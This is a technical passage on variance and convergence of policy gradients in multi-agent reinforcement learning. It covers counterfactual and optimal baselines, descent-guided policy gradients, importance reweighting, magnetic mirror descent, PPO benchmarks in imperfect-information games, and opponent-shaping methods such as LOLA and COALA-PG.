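The linear bound also holds in this game but is of little use. With $B = 1/2$ and $\epsilon_j = 1/2$, it allows up to $(N-1)/16$ of extra variance, which is 0.56 for ten players, while the actual figure is about 0.00024. A bound on the variance alone is not enough to determine how many games a learner must play, because that also depends on the size of the gradient.

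Lowe and colleagues say that the probability of a step in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of players. In this game, though, samples from unsuccessful games are zero, so the learner mostly stays where it is instead of moving the wrong way. With ten players, it takes 1,024 games on average to get a success. Lowe and colleagues call the example somewhat artificial and note that the problem is particularly severe when rewards are sparse.

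The proposition as stated uses a different reward, which pays 1 whenever all the players agree, whether on 0 or on 1, and the result is false for that reward. When each player is equally likely to choose 0 or 1, a player who leans toward 1 gains as much when the others all choose 1 as it loses when they all choose 0. The exact gradient is therefore zero, so there is no right direction, and even a learner with exact gradients would not move. The proof in the appendix uses the reward for all ones instead, and the exponential result is correct for that game.

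### Counterfactual baselines

In the game of sums, the noise arises because the others' total multiplies player $i$'s own random score. That total does not depend on player $i$'s action, so the player can subtract it. Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), a method that Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, does this with the baseline

$$b(s,a_{-i}) = \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid s)\,Q(s,a_{-i},a_i').$$

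The counterfactual baseline for player $i$ is the expected return if the others kept their actual actions and player $i$ drew a new one from its policy. Subtracting this baseline from the value of the joint action leaves player $i$'s local advantage. The gradient remains unbiased because the players choose their actions independently in each state.

In the game of sums, the baseline equals the others' total, so every gradient sample is exactly 1/2 for any number of players. More generally, Kuba and colleagues prove that COMA's variance exceeds that of the own-action critic by at most $(\epsilon_i B)^2/(1-\gamma^2)$. This bound does not contain the number of players, but it depends on $\epsilon_i$, which can be very large if, for example, one player can undo the mistakes of all the others with a single action.

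COMA helps much less in the game that rewards only all ones. Its baseline for player $i$ is 1/2 if all the other players chose 1, and 0 otherwise. When the others all choose 1, player $i$ now learns from either action, because choosing 0 gives a negative advantage. This makes useful samples twice as common, so the number of games needed for a ratio of one falls from $2^N-1$ to $2^{N-1}-1$. With ten players, it falls from 1,023 to 511.

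No baseline of this kind could do better. Kuba and colleagues split the variance at each time step into parts due to the state, the other players' actions and player $i$'s own action. A baseline affects only the last of these, which COMA already reduces to zero in this game. The remaining variance comes from whether the other players cooperate.

### The optimal baseline

In most games, COMA's baseline does not minimise the variance. It weights each possible action by its probability, but rare actions have larger scores and therefore contribute more noise. Kuba and colleagues derive the best baseline by writing the variance as a quadratic function of $b$ and finding its minimum:

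$$b^*(s,a_{-i}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{a_i}\big[Q(s,a_{-i},a_i)\,\|\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{a_i}\big[\|\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\|^2\big]}.$$

Any other baseline $b$ adds $(b-b^*)^2$ times the average squared score length.

Calculating the full score for every action takes a lot of computation in a neural network, so Kuba and colleagues use only the score with respect to the network's output layer. For a softmax policy, which turns the network's outputs into probabilities, each action's weight is then proportional to $\pi(a)\,(1+\|\pi\|^2-2\pi(a))$, where $\|\pi\|^2$ is the sum of the squared probabilities. For continuous actions, they estimate the baseline from 1,000 actions sampled from the policy.

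They illustrate the difference with one player who has three actions, holding the others' actions fixed.

| Action | Probability | Value | Weight in optimal baseline | Value minus COMA baseline | Value minus optimal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.14 | −9.7 | −41.7 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.43 | −10.7 | −42.7 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.43 | 88.3 | 56.3 |

COMA's baseline is 11.7 and the optimal baseline is about 43.7. Kuba and colleagues report a variance of 1,321 without a baseline, 1,015 with COMA's and 673 with the optimal one. The COMA figure contains an arithmetic error and should be about 1,020. The optimal baseline therefore needs about a third fewer samples than COMA's for the same precision. The example doesn't show how gradient noise grows with $N$, because the other players' actions never change.

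Kuba and colleagues then tested the optimal baseline on battles in the video game StarCraft II, where each learner controls one unit and the team fights scripted enemies. On three easy maps, adding the baseline to COMA made training more stable and raised the final reward. On harder maps, they added it to a multi-agent version of PPO, and the win rate on one map rose from zero to 90%.

Kuba and colleagues also measured how much the size of the gradient fluctuated during training. On a map with three learning units, its standard deviation fell by 67%, from 0.0667 to 0.0220. The reduction was smaller, 40%, on a map with 27 learning units, although they write that the benefit grows with the number of agents.

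The results were weaker in Multi-Agent MuJoCo, a benchmark where each learner controls one part of a simulated robot, such as a leg. The fluctuations fell by 3% to 9% on four robots, but no reduction exceeded two standard errors. The optimal baseline improved PPO's final performance on most of the robots. In all the PPO comparisons, Kuba and colleagues left generalized advantage estimation out of both versions, so the results do not show an improvement over PPO as researchers normally use it.

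*Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends this analysis to baselines that average over the actions of a group of players instead of a single player. It splits the variance into a part from the group's actions and a part from everyone else's.

### The cost of learning the critic

The theorems of Kuba and colleagues assume exact critics, so they leave out much of the sampling required. With ten players in the earlier game that rewards players only when all choose 1, an exact own-action critic would value choosing 1 at 1/512 and choosing 0 at 0. The variance of a gradient estimate from a single game would then equal the squared gradient, as it would for any number of players.

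But the critic has to learn the value 1/512 from games. Estimating it with a standard error as large as the value takes 511 games in which the player chooses 1, or about 1,022 games in total, almost exactly the number the learner needed without a critic. In the game of sums, too, learning the own-action values from the same games does not reduce the number of games needed. A critic reduces that number only if it can reuse information from earlier updates or similar states.

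A joint-action critic has a different problem. Its input grows linearly with the number of players, as Lowe and colleagues point out, and the number of joint actions it may have to tell apart grows exponentially.

Even so, a joint-action critic can be easier to train, because the return varies less once the critic has everyone's actions as input. Lowe and colleagues give this as the intuitive reason for using such a critic, and say that it reduces the variance of the gradient. Kuba and colleagues prove that, when critics are exact, using a joint-action critic increases that variance.

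Lowe and colleagues tested joint-action critics in MADDPG, a multi-agent version of DDPG. The policies are deterministic, and each player finds its gradient by differentiating the critic with respect to its own action. This gradient does not use a score, so the linear bound does not apply directly. In one task, a speaker knows which of three landmarks is the target and has to direct a listener to it. After 25,000 episodes, the listener reached the target 84.0% of the time with MADDPG, 13.6% with REINFORCE, and 32.0% with ordinary DDPG, in which each critic received only one player's information.

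The benefit was smaller in a task where players spread out to cover landmarks without colliding. With three players, MADDPG reduced collisions from 0.375 to 0.209 per episode. With six, it reduced them from 1.585 to 1.366, and the average distance from the landmarks was almost the same for both methods.

Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, compared MAPPO, which has a central critic, with IPPO, which has local ones, on a task where the players are dispatchers assigning computing jobs to servers. The two methods performed similarly with two players. With five, MAPPO's reward was −21.6 and IPPO's was −23.0. With ten, the rewards were −29.4 ± 2.1 and −28.7 ± 2.8, so neither method was clearly better. This agrees with the mixed results in cooperative benchmarks and in Fan and Farina's two-player games. Access to global information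 helps in some tasks, such as the speaker and listener task, but it does not reliably reduce the number of samples needed as $N$ grows.

Yang and Liu also list COMA's variance as growing linearly with $N$, reasoning that it removes a player's own noise but not the noise from others. With an exact critic the reverse is true, because the baseline subtracts the effect of the others' current actions. But with a learned critic, errors that vary with the others' actions could bring that noise back.

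### When more players do not add noise

A player $j$ whose actions cannot affect player $i$'s return has $\epsilon_j = 0$ and adds nothing to the sum $\sum_{j\neq i}\epsilon_j^2$ in the linear bound. If each player's return depends on only a few neighbours, the noise depends on the number of neighbours and stops growing with the total number of players.

If every player receives the average of the choices instead of the sum, the variance and the squared gradient both shrink by a factor of $N^2$, so the number of games needed for a given relative accuracy stays the same. The next table compares four rewards for players who choose $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability.

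| Player $i$ receives | Gradient | Variance of one sample | Games for a ratio of one, $N = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all choices | $1/2$ | $(N-1)/4$ | 9 |
| Average of all choices | $1/(2N)$ | $(N-1)/(4N^2)$ | 9 |
| Own choice plus two neighbours' choices | $1/2$ | $1/2$ | 2 |
| Own choice plus the average of the others' choices | $1/2$ | $1/(4(N-1))$ | 1 |

In the last row, extra players make learning easier because the average of many independent choices barely changes from game to game, while the player's own choice matters as much as before.

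In games with many players, *mean-field* methods replace the list of everyone's actions with a summary, such as the average action of a player's neighbours, so the critic's input does not grow with the number of players. Yang and Liu say the variance of these methods does not depend on $N$, but only if the players are interchangeable. An average would not show that one player has an unusual role or ability. The methods also find an equilibrium of the simplified game, which may not be an equilibrium of the original $N$-player game.

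Interchangeable players can also share one policy, so that one game provides $N$ scores for the same parameters. In the game of sums, the combined gradient sample is then $(a_1+\dots+a_N)^2/2$, with mean $N/2$ and variance $N(N-1)/2$. The ratio of squared gradient to variance is $N/(2(N-1))$, which approaches 1/2 as $N$ grows, so averaging about two games gives a ratio of one even with thousands of players. Sharing a policy does not help in the game that rewards only all ones, where the ratio remains $1/(2^N-1)$ because all the scores in a game depend on the same rare success.

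### Descent-guided policy gradient

Yang and Liu propose a way to reduce the noise when the players differ and share one reward. Their method, descent-guided policy gradient (DG-PG), uses an engineering model of what a good overall state looks like. In the server task, it works as follows:

1. Record the system state $x$, which lists the load on each server.
2. Calculate a reference state $\tilde x$ that divides the total load in proportion to the servers' capacities.
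3. For each player, calculate the effect $z_i$ of its action on the state. This is the size of the job it assigned, placed at the server it chose.
4. Calculate the guidance term $\langle x-\tilde x,\,z_i\rangle$ from the state after the action. It is positive if the player sent work to an overloaded server.
5. Replace the estimated advantage $\hat A_i$ with $(1-\alpha)\hat A_i-\alpha\langle x-\tilde x,\,z_i\rangle$, where $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1.

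The guidance term involves only the servers that the player's action affects, so its noise need not grow with the number of players. Yang and Liu's main assumptions are that the load on any one server changes by a bounded amount per step however many players there are, that the reference does not depend on the players' policies, and that moving toward the reference always improves the expected return.

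Under these assumptions, they prove that the best choice of $\alpha$ reduces the gradient's variance from $O(N)$ to $O(1)$, meaning from linear growth to a constant limit. If $\sigma_J^2$ is the variance of the ordinary estimate, $\sigma_G^2$ is the variance of the guidance estimate and $\rho$ is their correlation, the smallest possible variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_J^2\,\sigma_G^2\,(1-\rho^2)}{\sigma_J^2+\sigma_G^2+2\rho\,\sigma_J\sigma_G}.$$

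As $\sigma_J^2$ grows, this variance approaches $\sigma_G^2(1-\rho^2)$, but the best $\alpha$ also approaches 1, so the learner increasingly relies on the engineering model rather than the return. With any fixed $\alpha$, the term $(1-\alpha)^2\sigma_J^2$ still grows linearly. Yang and Liu claim that the number of training iterations does not depend on $N$, but they combine a fixed $\alpha$ with the constant variance that only the best $\alpha$ achieves.

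They measured both variances in a one-step game where players share resources of limited capacity. The ordinary estimate's variance rose somewhat faster than linearly, from 8.9 with five players to about 5,700 with 1,500. The guidance estimate's variance levelled off at about 2. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the weight Yang and Liu used in their large experiments, the ordinary estimate would contribute a variance of about 57 with 1,500 players. This is a hundredfold reduction, but most of the remaining noise would still come from the return.

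DG-PG estimates a different gradient from the ordinary one, so Yang and Liu also prove that the two gradients are zero at the same policies. The proof depends heavily on their assumption about the reference. By their argument, the original gradient can be zero only if the system matches the reference in every state it visits, yet they say the reference may be unreachable. For the server task, they prove that moving toward the reference balances the load, but they assume that better balance improves the actual objective.

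In the simulated server task with ten players, DG-PG reached a reward of −9.7, while MAPPO and IPPO reached about −29 after training for 2.5 times as many episodes. Yang and Liu then used DG-PG to train up to 1,500 players, a scale at which MAPPO and IPPO failed to converge. DG-PG came within 10% of its final reward in fewer than ten episodes on average, and training 1,500 players took about 35 minutes on a laptop.

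At that scale its test reward was −10.41, slightly better than the −10.66 for a central dispatcher that applied a simple rule to the state of every server, and random assignment scored −29.01. With 100 or fewer players, the dispatcher was slightly better. In a second task, where players controlled power generators, DG-PG scored −13.8 with 1,500 players, while two conventional controllers scored about −18.

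These tests show that DG-PG can train large teams when a suitable engineering model exists. They are weaker evidence that lower noise explains its lead over MAPPO and IPPO, because only DG-PG used the model's information about which actions were good. When Yang and Liu compared several weights $\alpha$ on this information with 50 players, a lower weight gave a slightly better final result. The best reward was −8.75 with $\alpha = 0.2$ and −9.04 with $\alpha = 0.8$, although training was faster at first with the higher weight.

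## Policy gradients when the opponents are also learning

The gradient estimators described so far treat the other players' policies as fixed. If the other players are also learning, their policies change after every update. Researchers call this *non-stationarity*, but the term covers three separate problems, and playing more games against the current opponent solves only the first. First, some of the data is stale because it was collected against policies that the other players no longer use. Second, even with fresh data, the gradient measures the effect of changing player 1's policy while player 2's stays the same, so it leaves out player 2's response. Third, both players can follow exact, up-to-date gradients and still cycle without converging.

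### Reweighting old rollouts

The simplest way to avoid stale data is to discard every rollout after one update, as plain REINFORCE does. Reweighting lets a learner keep old rollouts by counting each one according to how much more or less likely it has become. If player $j$ used policy $\mu_j$ when the rollout took place and now uses $\pi_j$, the weight is

$$w(\tau) = \prod_t \prod_j \frac{\pi_j(a_{j,t} \mid s_t)}{\mu_j(a_{j,t} \mid s_t)}.$$

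The game's transition probabilities are the same in old and new rollouts, so they cancel in the weights. In matching pennies, suppose only player 2 has changed, and its probability of showing heads has gone from $q = 0.6$ to $q = 0.4$. Rounds in which player 2 showed heads get a weight of $0.4/0.6 = 2/3$, and rounds in which it showed tails get $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$. The reweighted average reward for heads is $0.6 \times \tfrac23 - 0.4 \times 1.5 = -0.2$, which is correct for the new opponent.

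The calculation requires the old and new action probabilities of every player whose policy has changed. A trainer who controls all the players has these probabilities, but a learner facing an independent opponent does not have the opponent's. Holeček and Lisý (2026) point out in *NashDreamer* that a learner who cannot observe its opponent's actions cannot distinguish a shift in the opponent's policy from the randomness of the game.

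The larger problem is variance. Each ratio averages 1 over the old data, so the whole weight does too, but its spread compounds. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio*, prove that if the players act independently and player $j$'s ratio has variance $\chi_j^2$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\prod_j \rho_j\Big) = \prod_j (1+\chi_j^2) - 1.$$

This is because the mean square of a product of independent quantities is the product of their mean squares, and each ratio has a mean square of $1 + \chi_j^2$. In the example above, that is $0.6 \times (\tfrac23)^2 + 0.4 \times 1.5^2 = 1.17$. The same compounding happens over time steps. As a rule of thumb, the mean square of the whole weight is the number of old games worth one new game. The table assumes that every opponent makes the same shift from 0.6 to 0.4 in every round.

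| Opponents | Rounds per game | Old games worth one new game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 10 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 10 | about 2,200 |
| 10 | 10 | about 5 million |

With continuous actions, the variance can be infinite. *Sample complexity of variance-reduced policy gradient* (2026) notes that this happens with normally distributed actions. It happens whenever the new policy's variance is at least twice the old one's, which is an easy condition to meet.

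Small policy changes limit the variance of the importance weights. *Variance Reduced Policy Gradient Method for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds this variance after $t+1$ steps by $\exp(2G(t+1)\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert)$, where $G$ is the maximum norm of the score and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the old and new parameters. To keep the same bound in a game twice as long, the policy parameters can change only half as much.

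Zhao and Li tested this in cooperative games by running PPO with either the product of all the players' ratios (the joint weight) or each player's own ratio. At standard settings, $\chi^2$ was only about 0.0006 per update, and the two versions earned the same return with up to 160 players but differed by 4% to 8% with 320. With smaller batches and a learning rate 50 times higher, PPO clipped the joint weight in 20% to 45% of cases at the largest team sizes and never clipped the individual ratios. In a simulation of 196 traffic intersections, training with the joint weight collapsed even at standard settings. The formula gives a variance of only 0.12 for 196 players with $\chi^2 = 0.0006$, so the traffic policies probably moved further in each update.

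Zhao and Li conclude that the joint weight has no benefit. But their proof compares the two gradients before the policies have changed, when every ratio equals 1. Once the policies have changed, only the joint weight gives the gradient against the other players' current policies. Using only each player's own ratio leaves the others' changes uncorrected, which reduces variance but adds bias. The bias is small when the steps are small.

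In *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zawalski, Michalewski and colleagues (2021) present MA-Trace, a method that caps each joint ratio, usually at 1. They prove that the critic then learns the value of a policy somewhere between the old and new ones. In matching pennies, capping player 2's ratios at 1 reduces the weight of 1.5 to 1, so the reweighted reward for heads becomes $0.4 - 0.4 = 0$. This is the correct value against $q = 0.5$, halfway between the old opponent and the new one.

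Without the weights, MA-Trace was unstable and performed poorly in StarCraft battles where 30 computers collected data in parallel. Communication delays made the data only slightly out of date, and the enemy was a fixed program. Zawalski and colleagues leave open whether the weights can also correct for changes caused by other learners. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, reports that V-trace, the single-agent method behind MA-Trace, needs some fresh data mixed in with the old to keep its variance bounded, even though its weights are clipped.

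A learned model of the game can make the weights unnecessary, because the current policies can play new games inside it to generate fresh training data. NashDreamer learns such a model from both players' actions. Holeček and Lisý still used an update designed for data from other policies in their experiments, partly to match the model-free method they compared against. NashDreamer improved sample efficiency early in training in their five test games.

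### Cycling with exact gradients

Suppose now that both players always have perfect, current information. In matching pennies, write $x = 2p-1$ and $y = 2q-1$, so that both are zero at the equilibrium. Player 1's expected return is $xy$ and player 2's is $-xy$. Player 1's exact gradient with respect to $x$ is therefore $y$, and player 2's with respect to $y$ is $-x$. If both take a step of size $\eta$ at the same time, the new policies are

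$$x' = x + \eta y, \qquad y' = y - \eta x.$$

Squaring and adding, the cross terms cancel:

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

Every update multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, which is greater than 1 for any step size. Starting from $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.6$ with $\eta = 0.1$, the pair goes around the equilibrium once in about 63 steps, and the distance grows from 0.63 to 0.87. Partway through the next circuit, one player's probability reaches 0 or 1. With $\eta = 0.01$, a circuit takes about 628 steps and increases the distance by only 3%.

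If the players instead estimate their gradients from rollouts, with variance $v$ in each estimate, the noise adds $2\eta^2 v$ to the expected squared distance at every step. Playing more games per estimate reduces this term but does not change the factor of $1+\eta^2$.

The average of the policies over a circuit is close to the equilibrium, even though no single policy is. This is why CFR and fictitious play rely on averages. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly best-responds to the average of the opponent's past policies. Obtaining the average takes an extra step when the policies are neural networks.

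The alternative is to change the update so that the latest policy converges. Suppose each player also pays a penalty for departing from uniform play, $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}x^2$ for player 1 and $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}y^2$ for player 2. The updates become

$$x' = (1-\eta\alpha)x + \eta y, \qquad y' = (1-\eta\alpha)y - \eta x,$$

and the squared distance now changes by a factor of $(1-\eta\alpha)^2 + \eta^2$. This is below 1 when

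$$\eta < \frac{2\alpha}{1+\alpha^2}.$$

For small steps, $\alpha$ has to exceed a threshold slightly above $\eta/2$. With $\eta = 0.1$, a pull of $\alpha = 0.04$ is too weak, while $\alpha = 0.2$ halves the distance about every 46 steps.

More samples help again once the update shrinks the distance. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the noise and the pull balance at a typical distance of about $0.82/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of games per update. This distance is about 0.08 with 100 games per update and 0.008 with 10,000.

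Matching pennies is a favourable case because uniform play is the equilibrium. If player 1 instead wins 2 when both coins show heads, and all other payoffs stay the same, the equilibrium is for both players to show heads with probability 0.4. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the players settle at about 0.42 and 0.39, and their average exploitability is 0.03. Halving $\alpha$ roughly halves the exploitability but also requires smaller steps.

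### Magnetic mirror descent

Magnetic mirror descent (MMD), which Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues introduced in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (2022), applies the same idea to larger games. At each decision, the new policy is

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q_t(a)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) - \frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t).$$

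KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term favours actions with high values against the current opponent. The second pulls the policy toward a fixed policy $\rho$, the *magnet*, which is usually uniform. The third limits how far the policy moves in one update. The solution has a closed form:

$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \big[\pi_t\,\rho^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta Q_t}\big]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}.$$

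With two actions and a uniform magnet, the update adds $\eta$ times the difference in action values to the log-odds of heads, then divides the sum by $1+\alpha\eta$. At $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.6$, with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the log-odds go from 1.386 up to 1.426 and then down to 1.398. Player 1's probability of heads rises to 0.802, whereas without the magnet it would rise to 0.806.

Sokota and colleagues prove that MMD converges exponentially fast in two-player zero-sum matrix games if $\eta \le \alpha/L^2$, where $L$ bounds how quickly the gradients change with the policies. In matching pennies $L = 1$, so the theorem requires about twice the pull calculated above. The result extends to sequential games when MMD is applied to the probabilities of whole sequences of actions. For the version that updates each decision separately, which is the practical one for reinforcement learning,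 they observed convergence but did not prove it. The theorem also assumes exact action values.

With a fixed $\alpha$, the limit is a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which each player maximises return plus a bonus for randomness, so some exploitability remains. Sokota and colleagues reduced this exploitability by lowering $\alpha$ over time or by letting the magnet follow the current policy. Regularized Nash dynamics (R-NaD), a related method, periodically resets its reference policy to the current one. Holeček and Lisý chose R-NaD as their main method partly because it provably converges to a Nash equilibrium.

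In small games, the two modified versions of MMD performed about as well as CFR or better, but CFR+, an improved variant of CFR, performed best. In abrupt dark hex and phantom tic-tac-toe, neural networks trained with MMD were much less exploitable than those trained with PPO, and PPO did not reliably reduce exploitability during training. However, Sokota and colleagues tuned MMD and ran PPO at its default settings.

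### Testing ordinary policy gradients against specialised methods

Rudolph and colleagues asked whether that difference came from the algorithm or the tuning. PPO already has counterparts to all three of MMD's terms. It raises expected return, limits each update by clipping, and usually includes an *entropy bonus*, a reward for random play that acts like a uniform magnet. They hypothesized that, with proper tuning, generic policy gradient methods like PPO match or beat deep learning methods based on fictitious play, double oracle (the game-theoretic algorithm behind PSRO) or CFR in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information.

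They compared seven algorithms. Three were generic policy gradient methods: PPO, phasic policy gradient (PPG) and MMD. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) represented fictitious play, PSRO represented double oracle and ESCHER represented CFR. The seventh was R-NaD, which they class as a non-standard policy gradient method.

The five games were liar's dice with two five-sided dice per player, and two versions each of 3×3 dark hex and phantom tic-tac-toe. A player who tries an occupied cell chooses again in the classical versions and loses the turn in the "abrupt" versions. The table lists each game's size and the first player's expected return at equilibrium. The last column shows the exploitability that only the best tenth of PSRO's settings matched or beat, where 1 means a best responder always wins.

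| Game | Information sets | First player's value | PSRO, best tenth of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice | 15.7 million | 0.02 | not listed |
| Dark hex | 6.1 million | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Abrupt dark hex | 27.3 million | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 0.55 | 0.80 |

Computing exact exploitability in games this large was itself an advance. Most earlier papers reported it only for much smaller games, such as Leduc hold'em with 936 information sets, or evaluated programs by playing them against each other. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that represents each player's policy by sequences of that player's own actions, a representation about 1,000 times more compact than the full game tree. One evaluation takes less than two minutes.

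The first stage of the experiment tested 50 random settings for each algorithm and game, with three random seeds per setting, for a total of 5,250 runs. The second stage reran the five best settings for each with ten new seeds, which added 1,750 runs and prevented lucky seeds from inflating the results. Every run lasted 10 million steps, and the experiment used over 345,000 hours of processor time.

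PPO, PPG and MMD had the lowest exploitability overall, at roughly equal levels. ESCHER was uncompetitive in all five games. PSRO did poorly in abrupt dark hex and both versions of phantom tic-tac-toe. In classical dark hex, where the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins, several PSRO settings found an equilibrium with some seeds but not others. NFSP and R-NaD approached or matched PPO, PPG and MMD in a few cases but usually did worse. Direct matches gave a similar ranking.

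The tuning results help explain PPO's earlier failures. Generic policy gradient methods did best on average with an entropy coefficient between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. In the matching pennies calculation, too, a pull that is too weak for the step size does not stop the cycling.

Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have established their hypothesis. Four of their five games are similar, and they tested only one algorithm from each rival family, although PSRO alone has dozens of variants. Training stopped at 10 million steps, and preliminary tests suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving. This limit matters most for PSRO, which has to solve a new reinforcement learning problem at every iteration. Giving each of PSRO's best responses up to 20 times as many training games made the results worse, probably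 because it left time for fewer iterations.

The starting points for tuning also favoured the generic methods. These methods' default entropy coefficient, 0.05, came from earlier work on MMD that used two of the same games, while most of NFSP's defaults came from an example for Leduc hold'em. The random settings did cover the usual entropy coefficient of 0.01. Rudolph and colleagues say that readers should scrutinise their tuning because they expected the rival methods to lose, and they published all the runs. The results are strong evidence that earlier papers underestimated PPO, but weaker evidence that the other approaches cannot match it.

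### Differentiating through the opponent's update

Regularisation can stop the cycling, but the gradient still doesn't account for the opponent's response. This matters most in games that are not zero-sum. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player receives −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 0 and the cooperator −3. Defecting gains 1 point against any fixed opponent in a single round, so exact gradients lead both players to defect, and each receives −2 instead of the −1 they would get by both cooperating.

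Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a gradient that looks one step ahead. Their method, LOLA, assumes that the opponent is about to take an ordinary gradient step of size $\beta$, and evaluates player 1's return after that step:

$$V_1\big(\theta_1,\;\theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2\big), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \beta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2).$$

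The opponent's step depends on $\theta_1$, because player 1's policy affects which changes look profitable to player 2. LOLA differentiates through this dependence, which adds a term to the ordinary gradient:

$$\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1 + \beta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1\big)^{\!\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2.$$

In matching pennies, with $x$ and $y$ as the parameters, the extra term is $-\beta x$ for player 1 and $-\beta y$ for player 2. A pull toward uniform play of strength $\alpha = \beta$ gives the same updates, so LOLA also stops the cycling if $\beta$ is large enough for the step size. In the version where matching heads pays 2, LOLA's extra terms are zero at the true equilibrium of 0.4 and pull the players toward it, whereas a uniform magnet still pulls them toward uniform play.

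Foerster and colleagues tested repeated versions of both games, in which each player can respond to the previous round. *Tit-for-tat* in the prisoner's dilemma means copying the other player's last move.

| Method | Matching pennies: equilibrium play | Prisoner's dilemma: tit-for-tat | Prisoner's dilemma: reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient, exact | 0% | 20.8% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, exact | 98.8% | 81.0% | −1.06 |
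| Ordinary gradient, sampled | 13.2% | 20.0% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, sampled | 93.2% | 66.4% | −1.17 |

For ordinary gradients, removing all the sampling noise did not help in either game. For LOLA, it did.

LOLA's guarantees are weaker than these results might suggest. It assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner, but this is false when both players use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each player expects to shape the other without being shaped in return, and notes that LOLA can move away from stable solutions. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) partly addresses this by restoring a term that LOLA omits from the derivative. *LOQA* (2024) describes stable opponent shaping as a blend of LOLA and a more stable look-ahead rule with strong convergence guarantees.

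### Sampling the second derivative

A model-free learner has to estimate the mixed derivative $\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$ from rollouts. The score-function identity, applied once for each player, gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[G_2(\tau)\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\log\pi_1(\tau)\,\nabla_{\theta_2}\log\pi_2(\tau)^{\top}\big],$$

where $\log\pi_i(\tau)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of player $i$'s actions. Multiplying two sums of scores makes the estimate noisy in long games. Suppose two players toss fair coins for $T$ rounds of matching pennies, each with one sigmoid parameter. The variance of this estimate, divided by its squared mean, is $T + 3 - 4/T$. It is zero for one round, 12.6 for ten and about 103 for a hundred. Those are also the numbers of games needed to reduce the standard error to the size of the derivative itself.

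Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000 rollouts. They also considered a learner that assumes its opponent uses LOLA. Such a learner needs third derivatives, which they found hard to estimate from samples because the estimates have high variance.

The method also needs the opponent's parameters. If they are hidden, the learner can fit a model to the opponent's observed actions, but this adds variance and some bias. In the Coin Game, a player loses 2 points when the other player takes a coin of their colour. LOLA players took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to each other's parameters, and about 60% of the time when they used fitted models. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour.

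DiCE, which Foerster and other researchers published in 2018, makes higher derivatives easier to compute correctly. Software for policy gradients usually differentiates the return times the sum of the log-probabilities. This gives the right first derivative, but the mixed derivative comes out as zero, because no single log-probability contains both players' parameters. DiCE instead multiplies the return by

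$$\exp\big(\log\pi(\tau) - \mathrm{stop}[\log\pi(\tau)]\big),$$

where $\pi(\tau)$ is the product of both players' action probabilities and "stop" tells the software to treat its contents as a constant. The factor always equals 1, but each differentiation brings down another score, so derivatives of any order have the correct average. DiCE ensures the right expected value and does not remove the variance. It also allows LOLA to look several opponent updates ahead.

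Looking further ahead does not always help. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) used exact gradients and found that LOLA players cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when they looked a few steps ahead. When they looked many steps ahead, each player tried to extort the other, and both received low rewards.

### One learning run as one sample

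Meulemans and colleagues avoid second derivatives by letting the opponent actually learn during the rollout. In their method, COALA-PG, the opponent's learning rule becomes part of the environment. If the rule stays fixed, the learner again faces a single-player problem, and the ordinary policy gradient applies. One sample consists of the following steps:

1. Play $B$ games in parallel against an opponent with a given policy.
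2. Let the opponent update its policy using all $B$ games.
3. Repeat this for $M$ rounds of games, while the learner keeps its parameters fixed but remembers everything it has observed.
4. Update the learner's parameters once.

An action can affect the return in two ways. It changes the rest of the current game, and, through the opponent's next update, it changes every later game in the batch. COALA-PG therefore multiplies the score of an action in game $b$ by

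$$\frac1B\Big(R^{\,b}_{\text{now}} + \sum_{b'=1}^{B} R^{\,b'}_{\text{later}}\Big),$$

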